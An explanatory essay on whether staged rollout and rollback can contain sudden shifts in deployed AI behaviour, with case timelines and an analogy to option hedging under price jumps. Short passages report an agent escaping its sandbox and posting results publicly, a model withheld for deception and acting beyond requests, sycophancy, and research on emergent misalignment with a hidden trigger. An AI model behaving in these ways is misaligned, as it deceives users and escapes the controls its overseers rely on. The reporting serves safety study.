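# Can staged rollout and rollback keep up with abrupt shifts in deployed AI behaviour?

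## What are staged rollout and rollback, and what do they assume?

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new version of a service to a small share of its users or traffic and raises that share in steps. A rollback returns the service to an earlier version. Both practices come from ordinary web software, where engineers use them to catch faults that testing missed, and the companies that run large AI services now rely on them too. They are part of iterative deployment, the broader policy of releasing a system early, watching how people use it, and correcting what goes wrong. This policy suits faults that show early and worsen slowly. A sudden change in an AI system's behaviour is harder to handle this way, because much of the harm may come before anyone can respond.

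### What a developer deploys

A chatbot has several parts. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in plain language, that precedes every conversation. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages. Filters, often separate programs, block certain requests and answers. Serving software spreads requests over many machines, stores intermediate results and controls settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

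Changing just one of these may give users a system that behaves differently. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a caching change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, and a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes earlier bugs in the serving software that intermittently degraded Claude's answers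 in August and early September 2025.

A developer who stages only new weights would have staged none of this. The Australian government's standard for AI in its agencies covers more than weights. Its *Statement 35* requires agencies to check that the entire system ("code, model, data, and related components") is ready, and to understand what automatic model updates would do in production and how to switch them off.

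### A release from first test to rollback

A release begins with offline testing, before any user sees the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process at the time. Staff ran the candidate model on sets of test questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced testers then talked to it, and safety evaluations checked mainly for direct harms that a malicious user could cause. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage patterns with everyone else's.

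OpenAI has since added a pre-release test, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply, have the candidate model write a new one, and count undesired behaviours in the results. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast of how often a behaviour would occur after release was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were far larger. The method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also relies on past conversations, and people may use a more capable model differently.

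Shadow running comes closer to live conditions. AWS's *Continuous deployment* defines it as sending traffic to both the old and new models but returning only the old model's output to users. This adds no exposure, meaning the amount that can be harmed at a given moment. But because users reply to the old model's answers, shadow running doesn't show how a conversation with the new one would have unfolded. An agent, a model that acts through tools, is even harder to run in shadow because its actions must either take effect or happen in a simulated environment.

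The canary stage comes next, and is the first and smallest step in which real users get the new version. Engineers compare this group (the canary) with the rest of the service (the control). Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a release that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, it raises the error rate of the whole service by only one percentage point. That increase is so small that engineers have to plot each version separately to see it. Google also warns against ending the test after a handful of requests, or running it at a quiet hour, which would miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

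If the canary looks healthy, the developer widens the release and waits again. Graphite, which sells software-development tools, quotes Amazon as saying that its typical pipeline waits at least an hour after each single-machine stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after each later one. Some services instead use a blue/green deployment, in which two complete environments run side by side and the operator moves traffic from the old to the new after testing. Keeping the old environment running makes it easy to return to, but if the operator moves all traffic at once, every user is exposed to the new version at the same time.

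AI companies also stage releases by choosing who gets access. In June 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved customers, at the US government's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Google similarly restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon in September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricting access reduces exposure, but chosen customers are not a random sample, so their good experience is weaker evidence about what the general public will do with the model.

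Monitoring continues after full release, and the remedy for a serious fault is rollback. AWS lists two alternatives: a fallback, which replaces the model with a simpler rule, and a roll-through, which moves on to the next version. The Australian standard, in *Statement 36*, recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that an agency has defined in advance and leaves every other failure for people to analyse, so the quickest remedy covers only failures that were anticipated.

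### Why the signal is rarely plain

Failures in Google's example are unusually easy to detect because a failed web request returns an error code. But a chatbot that gives bad advice still returns a valid response. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk drawn from Microsoft's work on its Azure Copilot assistant, Burns (2025) explained that a change to a model or prompt makes some answers better and others worse. Engineers therefore have to judge the change in aggregate, over many kinds of input, before they can say whether to roll it back.

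Aggregate results can also mislead. OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B test both looked good for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the company withdrew it within days because the model flattered and indulged its users. Anthropic staff at first struggled to tell the Claude Code complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems.

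Judging behaviour in aggregate also takes time. *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, notes that an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance, whereas engineers want a canary rollout to finish in minutes or hours. For ordinary software, A/B tests measure what users prefer, while canary rollouts catch faults. With an AI model, the fault may be a shift in what its answers are like. The developer then has to wait days at each step to gather enough data or widen the release on little evidence.

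### The case for correcting as one goes

Developers' main argument for releasing in steps is that tests miss things. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Fortune (2025) described as recent in March of that year, makes this argument most fully. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across cognitive tasks, to arrive as a sudden break. On that view, each current system calls for more caution than its apparent power suggests, which is how the company explains its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

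Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune reports. According to The Decoder, he also argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment and a sensible response to what people knew then. Neither point counts against releasing in steps, but the first matters for any staged rollout, because a rule for widening a release has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear.

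OpenAI has since restated the policy with more qualifications. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) extended its rationale from the company's own learning to society's need for time to adapt to each level of capability, and added that the policy was not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safeguards would have to be in place before each increase in capability. Part of the evidence for safety would therefore be needed before each increase, whereas iterative deployment gathers it afterwards.

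The best evidence for the policy is a case where it worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model did things that no existing evaluation had caught. In one test, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results to a public code repository. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions, and restored limited access. Because few people had the model and the company could switch it off, OpenAI was able to learn from the incidents with fairly little harm.

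OpenAI's case for continuity covers progress from one model to the next, but not how fast harm grows within a single release, which is what a staged rollout depends on. Capabilities could rise smoothly for a decade and a particular update could still misbehave everywhere at once.

### Three conditions and a loss identity

Within a single release, correcting as one goes keeps harm small under three conditions:

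- Harm appears while exposure is still small.
- Harm grows slowly compared with the response time, which is the detection delay (from the start of the failure until someone or something recognises it) plus the time to decide and the time to act.
- Reversing the change ends the harm.

The first condition can fail simply because a fault is rare. Suppose a chat service has 10 million sessions a day and a 1% canary stage, which covers 100,000 of them. A fault that occurs in one session in 200,000 will more likely than not fail to appear in a full day of that canary, but at full release it will occur about 50 times a day. The third condition failed in a small way in OpenAI's own example, where the company quickly closed the public posting but other people had already read it and used the idea in their own work.

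A simple identity ties the conditions together:

**loss = exposure × harm rate × response time + harm that remains after reversal**

For a service with steady traffic, sessions per hour on the new version are a workable measure of exposure, and the harm rate is the share of those sessions that the fault harms. Google's canary example covers part of this, since the damage is proportional to the traffic that meets the defect and lasts only as long as the canary. Suppose a fault in the invented service harms 2% of sessions, the response time is three hours, and no harm remains after rollback.

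| Share on new version | Sessions per hour | Harmed sessions in three hours | Time until 1,000 harmed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,167 | 250 | 12 hours |
| 10% | 41,667 | 2,500 | 72 minutes |
| 50% | 208,333 | 12,500 | 14 minutes |
| 100% | 416,667 | 25,000 | 7 minutes |

The terms depend on each other. Google assumes that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one, which is reasonable for error codes. But a smaller canary provides evidence of a subtle change in behaviour more slowly, and the longer detection delay offsets some of the reduction in exposure.

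The harm rate can also change during a failure. Total harm is then the integral of exposure times harm rate, from the start of the failure to the end of the response. Suppose a fault at full release initially harms 10 sessions an hour, and the response ends three hours after the fault begins. If the hourly figure doubles every hour, the fault harms about 100 sessions in total. If it doubles every 15 minutes, the total is about 14,800.

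The identity also helps define "abrupt": a shift is abrupt if the loss within one response time is already unacceptable. Suppose the operator of the invented service can tolerate 1,000 harmed sessions. The 2% fault is then not abrupt at the canary stage, where it harms 250 sessions in three hours, but it is abrupt at a 10% share. Responding faster helps only to a limited extent. An O'Reilly guide to service reliability allots five minutes for an engineer to start investigating an alert and ten more for an effective fix. At full release, the fault would harm about 2,100 sessions in those 15 minutes, plus more during any delay in raising the alert. Investors face a similar limit when a price moves too far between two trades for them to hedge (offset the loss with a gain elsewhere).

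Whether a shift is abrupt therefore depends on how fast it spreads relative to how fast the operator can respond. A fault that spreads over a week is abrupt if the operator needs two weeks to recognise it. At the other extreme, an agent with permission to delete a customer's records, which have no backup, can do all its harm with one action in a single session. The whole loss then falls in the last term of the identity, and a shorter response time does not reduce it.

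## How has deployed AI behaviour changed suddenly, and how fast was it reversed?

Developers' accounts of past failures show how long it takes to respond. Some failures began when the developer changed the model's weights or prompt. Others came from faults in the serving software, not the model. Sometimes the model hadn't changed, but users found a harmful use for it and copied one another. The cause matters because a developer can stage a rollout only if there is a new version to release, and can roll back only if there is an older version to return to.

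### Changes that developers shipped

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the case with the fullest public timeline. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The prompt change came about three days after the rollout began, and the old model was fully back after about five.

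The staged rollout of this release lasted about a day, but recognising the problem took three days, by which time the rollout had finished. OpenAI has not published how many people used the new version, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but it was not on the testers' list of things to check, and no pre-release evaluation measured it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because the offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, and later called this "the wrong call".

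A longer A/B test might not have helped. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so more data could have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI has since said it will let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and will sometimes add a phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it directly.

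Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed much faster. It replies publicly to posts on the social network X. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, and the update reactivated a set of deprecated instructions. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted.

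xAI staff noticed the replies that morning and started to investigate. The company put the time until it disabled the bot at 16 hours, which would mean about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. Engadget's own report has the replies stopping "that evening". The two accounts agree if Engadget meant the US East Coast, where it was then 6 p.m. So the 16 hours look right, but they ended in a halt (stopping the system without replacing it by an earlier version). xAI also had to remove the old code and restructure the system before Grok resumed.

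Much of the delay fell overnight. If staff noticed the replies between 6 a.m. and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours, and the bot then stayed online for another 3 to 9. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove different instructions and compare the results. But xAI didn't need to know the cause to stop the bot, so it could have done so as soon as someone saw what the bot was posting.

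Grok's rate of harmful replies also depended on what people wrote to it. According to xAI, the instructions led the bot to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech, so a small canary stage on ordinary threads might have looked fairly normal. xAI did not say how many replies were harmful or how many people saw them. The replies were public, so people who had never used the bot could come across them too.

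Two of Anthropic's spring 2026 changes to Claude Code were milder and took longer to undo. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, accepting slightly worse results on most tasks in its internal tests in return for much shorter waits. Complaints came soon after, but instead of reversing the change, the company added notices and a selector so that users could raise the effort themselves. Most users kept the default, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April, 34 days after the change. Because Anthropic learned of the problem early, nearly all of the delay came from deciding to reverse the change.

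On 16 April, Anthropic changed Claude's system prompt to limit it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. It reversed the change four days later. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, and staff found a 3% drop only when they removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of evaluations. Anthropic had released the prompt alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user comparing that week's answers with the previous week's would have seen the combined effect of both changes.

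### How training can produce a jump between versions

New weights are much harder to inspect than a system prompt, which an engineer can read line by line, and a modest change in training can alter behaviour unrelated to its target. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly scored answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately would miss a combined effect like this.

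Researchers have produced larger shifts on purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. When the user in the training examples instead requested the insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misbehaviour did not appear, which suggests that the apparent intent in the examples mattered more than the code.

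They also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. This is perhaps the most difficult result for a staged rollout, because a canary stage would look healthy however long it ran if none of its users typed the trigger.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) examined when misalignment emerges during training. They trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They could produce the effect with a very small adapter, an add-on that pushes the model's internal activity along a single direction. The tendency to misbehave emerged over a short stretch of training, as that direction rotated sharply. The change in behaviour was clearest when the researchers amplified the adapter's effect.

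Users never see the intermediate versions of a model, so a sharp transition during training does not by itself mean a sharp change for them. But two candidates a few training steps apart can behave quite differently, so a developer should test the exact version that will ship. Both studies used narrow training data chosen to be harmful, and neither measured how often ordinary product updates cause similar changes.

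There is an older objection to claims of sudden change in language models. Around 2022, researchers had reported that some abilities were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose that a model must produce an answer 20 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models write), and that the score counts only answers with every token right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*²⁰:

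| Chance of each token being right | Chance of the whole answer being right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The left-hand column improves steadily, while the right-hand one seems to rise suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic appeared to improve smoothly when they scored it by the number of wrong tokens. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

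This objection suggests that someone running a service could get some warning by measuring the quantity that changes smoothly. But much real harm is all-or-nothing too. An agent that needs 20 correct steps to break into a database does no damage by that route if it completes only 19, so a steady rise in its reliability per step can cause a sudden jump in successful break-ins. Staged releases also make changes more abrupt, even if behaviour drifts gradually throughout training, because users go straight from one saved version to another, perhaps months of training apart.

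### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 involved no new model. The longest-running was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The share rose after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how traffic was spread across servers. InfoQ reported that it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

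At the invented service with 10 million sessions a day, that would be a rise from about 3,300 affected sessions an hour to about 67,000. The fault had been in the system for more than three weeks when a change that nobody thought risky multiplied the share of affected sessions by 20. A canary stage for the new load-balancing settings might have caught this, but only if engineers had compared answer quality as well as error rates and speed.

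The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud platform. Some users therefore had a clearly worse assistant for a whole session while others saw nothing wrong. These figures show how many users and requests were misrouted, but not how many received bad answers, because a misrouted message did not always produce one.

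The other two faults began around 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. Anthropic rolled back the setting on 2 September. The other fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it sometimes excluded the most likely next token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the effect on Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September.

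Anthropic opened a public incident in the first week of September. Complaints had been arriving for some time before then and spiked on 29 August, but the company could not readily connect them to a recent infrastructure change. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules added to the delay by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

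Some serving faults are easier to find. A simple check for unexpected characters would catch the stray Thai and Chinese, and Anthropic has since added such checks to its deployment process. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and by Anthropic's decision to rely on more evaluations of the model instead. Hearn's criticism is reasonable, because a sampling routine that drops the most likely token is wrong whatever text the model is generating, and engineers can test for that without judging the model's answers.

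The Claude Code caching bug of 26 March 2026 passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so few tests would have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find, one of which suppressed the bug in most of the sessions where staff were looking for it. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after the bug was introduced. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the error but Opus 4.6 did not.

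Meanwhile, the bug made Claude forget the reasons for its actions, and it probably used up customers' allowances too quickly. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. In both years, Anthropic learned of the faults from user reports before its own monitoring detected them.

### The same model, put to a new use

The sexualised images that Grok made around New Year 2026 followed a different course, because the harm could multiply without any change to the model. The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025 X offered users a feature for altering real photographs. People used it to undress women and children in pictures or put them in bikinis, and they could ask for this in public replies on X. Anyone who saw such a request could learn how to make one, so the number of people asking could grow.

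The image counts are estimates made afterwards. The New York Times (2026) estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, making up at least 41% of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in 11 days. It estimated that just over three million, or 65%, were sexualised images of men, women or children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as 190 a minute and the number showing children as about 23,000. The two totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only images of women.

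*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of the images, cites a Reuters article from 2 January reporting that Grok had attributed images of minors to lapses in safeguards. X first restricted the feature a week later, on 9 January, by limiting it to paying users, so detection was not the main problem. At the average rate of about 273,000 sexualised images a day, roughly 1.9 million of the three million would have appeared in that week, though the true figure depends on how the rate varied from day to day.

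Even then, the restriction was narrow. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that people could still generate pictures in the separate Grok app without a subscription. According to TechSpot (2026), the limit on X stopped free users only when they asked in public replies. They could still edit images on the desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app. DW reported that on 14 January the company announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. The standalone app reportedly continued to generate images undressing people after that.

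Because the editing feature was new, X had an earlier version to return to, the service as it was on 28 December. But a canary stage would have had trouble showing the danger, because it works best when users don't affect one another, and the harm rate depended on how many people had already seen the trick. A test group of 1% of users, scattered across the network, would mostly not have seen what the others in the group were doing, so it would have given too low an estimate of the harm once everyone had the feature.

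### A model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI avoided the need to roll back GPT-6.1 Astra by not releasing it. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not ship the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

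OpenAI had made the opposite choice in April 2025, when it let favourable user data outweigh a vague warning. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the new model had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is useful in an agent, so an A/B test of user ratings might well have favoured this model too. This time, however, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour in question and based its decision on the results.

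Withholding a model removes public exposure altogether, but it works only for faults that tests can find. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying cause in place. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, added that tests of a single agent do not always predict how a group will behave, and pointed to the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Baronchelli supported the decision to withhold the model but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely it was to cause harm. Because the model was withheld, nobody can check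 the test results against its behaviour in public use.

### How often do companies withdraw or revert a system?

News reports offer only a rough answer. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and used a language model to extract and classify the responses. Of the 6,893 entries they classified, between 19.5% and 25.2%, depending on the database, mention some restriction on the system. This category covers disabled features, suspended services, withdrawn products and rollbacks, as well as limits on where or how people may use a system. The taxonomy does not count rollbacks separately, so it cannot show how often companies use them.

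Among entries with a reported response, legal or regulatory action (33.5% to 44.6%) and investigations (30.1% to 42.8%) were more common than restrictions. Restrictions appear in about 14% to 18% of all entries when the total includes the 2,803 in which the language model found no reported response. That range is probably too low, because some of those 2,803 entries do not describe an AI incident.

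The labels are imprecise. One entry counts as a restriction because OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers personal questions and added reminders to take breaks, which few people would call a withdrawal, while an entry in which the owner of the news site CNET paused its AI-written articles has no restriction label. More importantly, each entry rests on one article, usually the first about the incident, so it would miss a withdrawal that came a week later. Popchanovska and colleagues also point out that much engineering work never reaches the press. A quiet rollback ten minutes after a bad release is the kind of work that would go unreported.

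Companies sometimes pull AI features quickly. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the summer of 2026, Google pulled an AI feature from Google Earth after a day and Meta pulled a photo tool from Instagram after a week.

### Response times compared

The cases in the table below became public because they went badly, so they probably overstate the usual response time, but they are still the relevant ones for judging whether rollback can deal with the failures that matter most. The shortest response took 16 hours. If the invented service had the fault from the earlier example, which harms 2% of sessions, 16 hours at full release would mean about 133,000 harmed sessions. The operator can tolerate 1,000, so it would have to keep the new version below 0.75% of traffic. If the response took five days, as GPT-4o's full rollback did, the limit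 would be 0.1%.

Faster detection would have helped most with GPT-4o and the serving faults. It would have helped little with Grok's image editing or Claude Code's reasoning effort. The companies heard about those problems early, but X took several days to act effectively, and Anthropic took weeks.

| Case | Onset | Detection | Decision and reversal | Time from onset | Reported exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
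| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Clear to staff by 27 April | Prompt change late on 27 April; rollback from 28 April, lasting about 24 hours | About 3 days to first remedy, 5 to full rollback | No count; ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users |
| Grok's antisemitic replies | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. Pacific | Morning of 8 July | Halt on 8 July, about 3 p.m. Pacific; code removed later | 16 hours to halt | No count |
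| Claude routing error | 5 August 2025; larger from 29 August | User reports, with a spike on 29 August | Fix on 4 September; complete everywhere by 18 September | 30 days to fix, 6 from the increase | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, then 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude stray characters | 25 August 2025 | User reports | Rollback on 2 September | 8 days | No count |
| Claude compiler fault | 26 August 2025 | User reports | Effect on Haiku 3.5 over by 5 September; Opus 3 rollback on 12 September | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 | No count |
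| Grok image editing | 29 December 2025 | In the press by 2 January 2026 | Paid users only from 9 January; technical limits announced on 14 January | 11 days to first limit, 16 to wider ones | 1.8 million to 3 million sexualised images |
| Claude Code reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | User complaints soon afterwards | Old default back on 7 April | 34 days | No count |
| Claude Code caching bug | 26 March 2026 | User reports; over a week to confirm the cause | Fix on 10 April | 15 days | Sessions idle for over an hour; no count |
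| Claude Code prompt line | 16 April 2026 | Wider evaluations during the investigation | Line removed on 20 April | 4 days | No count |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | Internal tests | Release cancelled, confirmed on 28 September 2026 | Not applicable | No public release |

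## Why can't an investor trade out of a sudden price jump?

A faster response would have reduced the harm in most of the failures described above, but finance has a precise account of when responding faster stops helping. Many investors limit their losses by trading as a price moves, selling a little after each fall and buying a little after each rise. This works while the price moves in small steps. But sometimes a price jumps, changing by a large amount before anyone can trade. The investor then takes the full loss before the next trade, and its size depends only on what they already held.

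### A call option and its hedge

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) on a given date. The seller receives a payment at the start and must deliver the share if the holder asks for it. If the strike is 100 and the share ends at 115, the holder buys it for 100 and the seller loses 15, less the initial payment. If the share ends at 90, the holder does nothing and the seller keeps the payment.

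Before that date, the option's value depends on the share price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which measures how much its price varies over a year. In 1973, the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that combines these. For a three-month call with a strike of 100 on a share that trades at 100, with a volatility of 20% and an interest rate of zero, the formula gives a value of 3.99. It also gives the option's delta, the amount its value changes when the share price moves by one point, which is 0.52 here. The seller can hedge by owning 0.52 shares, which gain 0.52 when the share price rises by a point and so roughly offset the rise in the option's value.

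This hedge soon goes out of date because delta changes with the share price, from about 0.84 when the share is at 110 to 0.16 when it is at 90. The seller therefore has to keep buying shares as the price rises and selling them as it falls, which traders call delta hedging. Each adjustment comes slightly too late, and in the example a one-point move in either direction costs the seller about 0.02 before any adjustment. Meanwhile, the seller gains because the option's value falls by about 0.03 each trading day as its final date approaches. The gain and the cost balance if the share moves by about 1.26 points a day, which is typical for a share with a volatility of 20% a year, so a seller who charges 3.99 can expect to break even.

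### Why faster trading stops helping

Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, asked what happens to this hedge if the share price can jump. Merton thought it pedantic to reject the Black–Scholes formula just because nobody can trade continuously. As long as the price follows a continuous path, the hedging error shrinks toward zero as the time between trades gets shorter. Trading four times as often roughly halves the typical error. If the price can jump, some of the error remains however often the seller trades.

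Merton's equation for the share price adds jumps to its ordinary movements:

**dS/S = (α − λk) dt + σ dZ + dq**

The left-hand side is the proportional change in the share price *S* over a very short time *dt*. The term σ *dZ* is the ordinary variation, where σ is the volatility and *dZ* is a small random shock. The term *dq* is the jump, which is zero except when important news arrives, on average λ times a year. The news multiplies the price by a random number *Y*, so a *Y* of 0.8 means a fall of 20%. The average proportional change in a jump is *k*, and subtracting λ*k* keeps the share's overall expected return at α. Merton was thinking mainly of news about a single company, such as the discovery of an oil well or a defeat in court.

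A hedge made of shares and cash can't match the option's value through such a jump. Its 0.52 shares gain or lose 0.52 for every point the share price moves, whether the price moves by one point or by 20, so a graph of the hedge's value against the share price is a straight line. The graph of the option's value is a curve that flattens towards zero as the share price falls and steepens as it rises, until the option gains almost a full point for every point on the share. The line touches the curve at a share price of 100, where their slopes are equal, and lies below it everywhere else. The seller owes the option's value but holds only the hedge, so a jump in either direction causes a loss.

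The table shows what happens to the seller in the example if the price moves at once from 100 to a new level.

| Share price after the move | Value of the option | Seller's result on the option | Result on 0.52 shares | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20.15 | −16.16 | +10.40 | −5.76 |
| 110 | 10.95 | −6.97 | +5.20 | −1.77 |
| 99 | 3.49 | +0.50 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| 90 | 0.71 | +3.28 | −5.20 | −1.92 |
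| 80 | 0.04 | +3.95 | −10.40 | −6.45 |

A single fall to 80 costs the seller 6.45, more than the seller was paid for the option. If the share instead falls to 80 in twenty quick steps of one point, and the seller adjusts the hedge after each one, the total loss is about 0.25. With forty steps of half a point, it is about 0.13. The final share price is the same in each case, but in the gradual falls the seller sells nearly all the shares on the way down. When the price jumps, a seller who adjusts every second is holding the same 0.52 shares as one who adjusts every day.

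If the seller held 0.20 shares instead, the gain on the option would offset almost all of the loss on the shares in a fall to 80. But an ordinary one-point rise would then cost the seller about a third of a point, and a jump to 120 would cost about 12. Merton notes one exception, which John Cox and Stephen Ross had used in their work on option prices. If the share price makes no ordinary small movements and every jump has the same known size, the seller can hold the number of shares that hedges that one kind of move. When jumps vary randomly in size, no mix of shares and cash hedges them all.

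Assuming a higher volatility doesn't help either. It would change the price of the option and the number of shares in the hedge, but the hedge's value would still move in a straight line with the share price. Merton concluded that no finite volatility put into the formula would have protected the seller from a jump.

It is uncertain how often prices truly jump. Merton listed several other explanations for the extreme returns in share-price records, including volatility that changes over time. For an investor running a hedge, the narrower question is whether the price moved further than the hedge could cover before the next trade. A very fast slide can do as much damage as a true jump if the investor can't trade during it.

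### A steady profit, then a large loss

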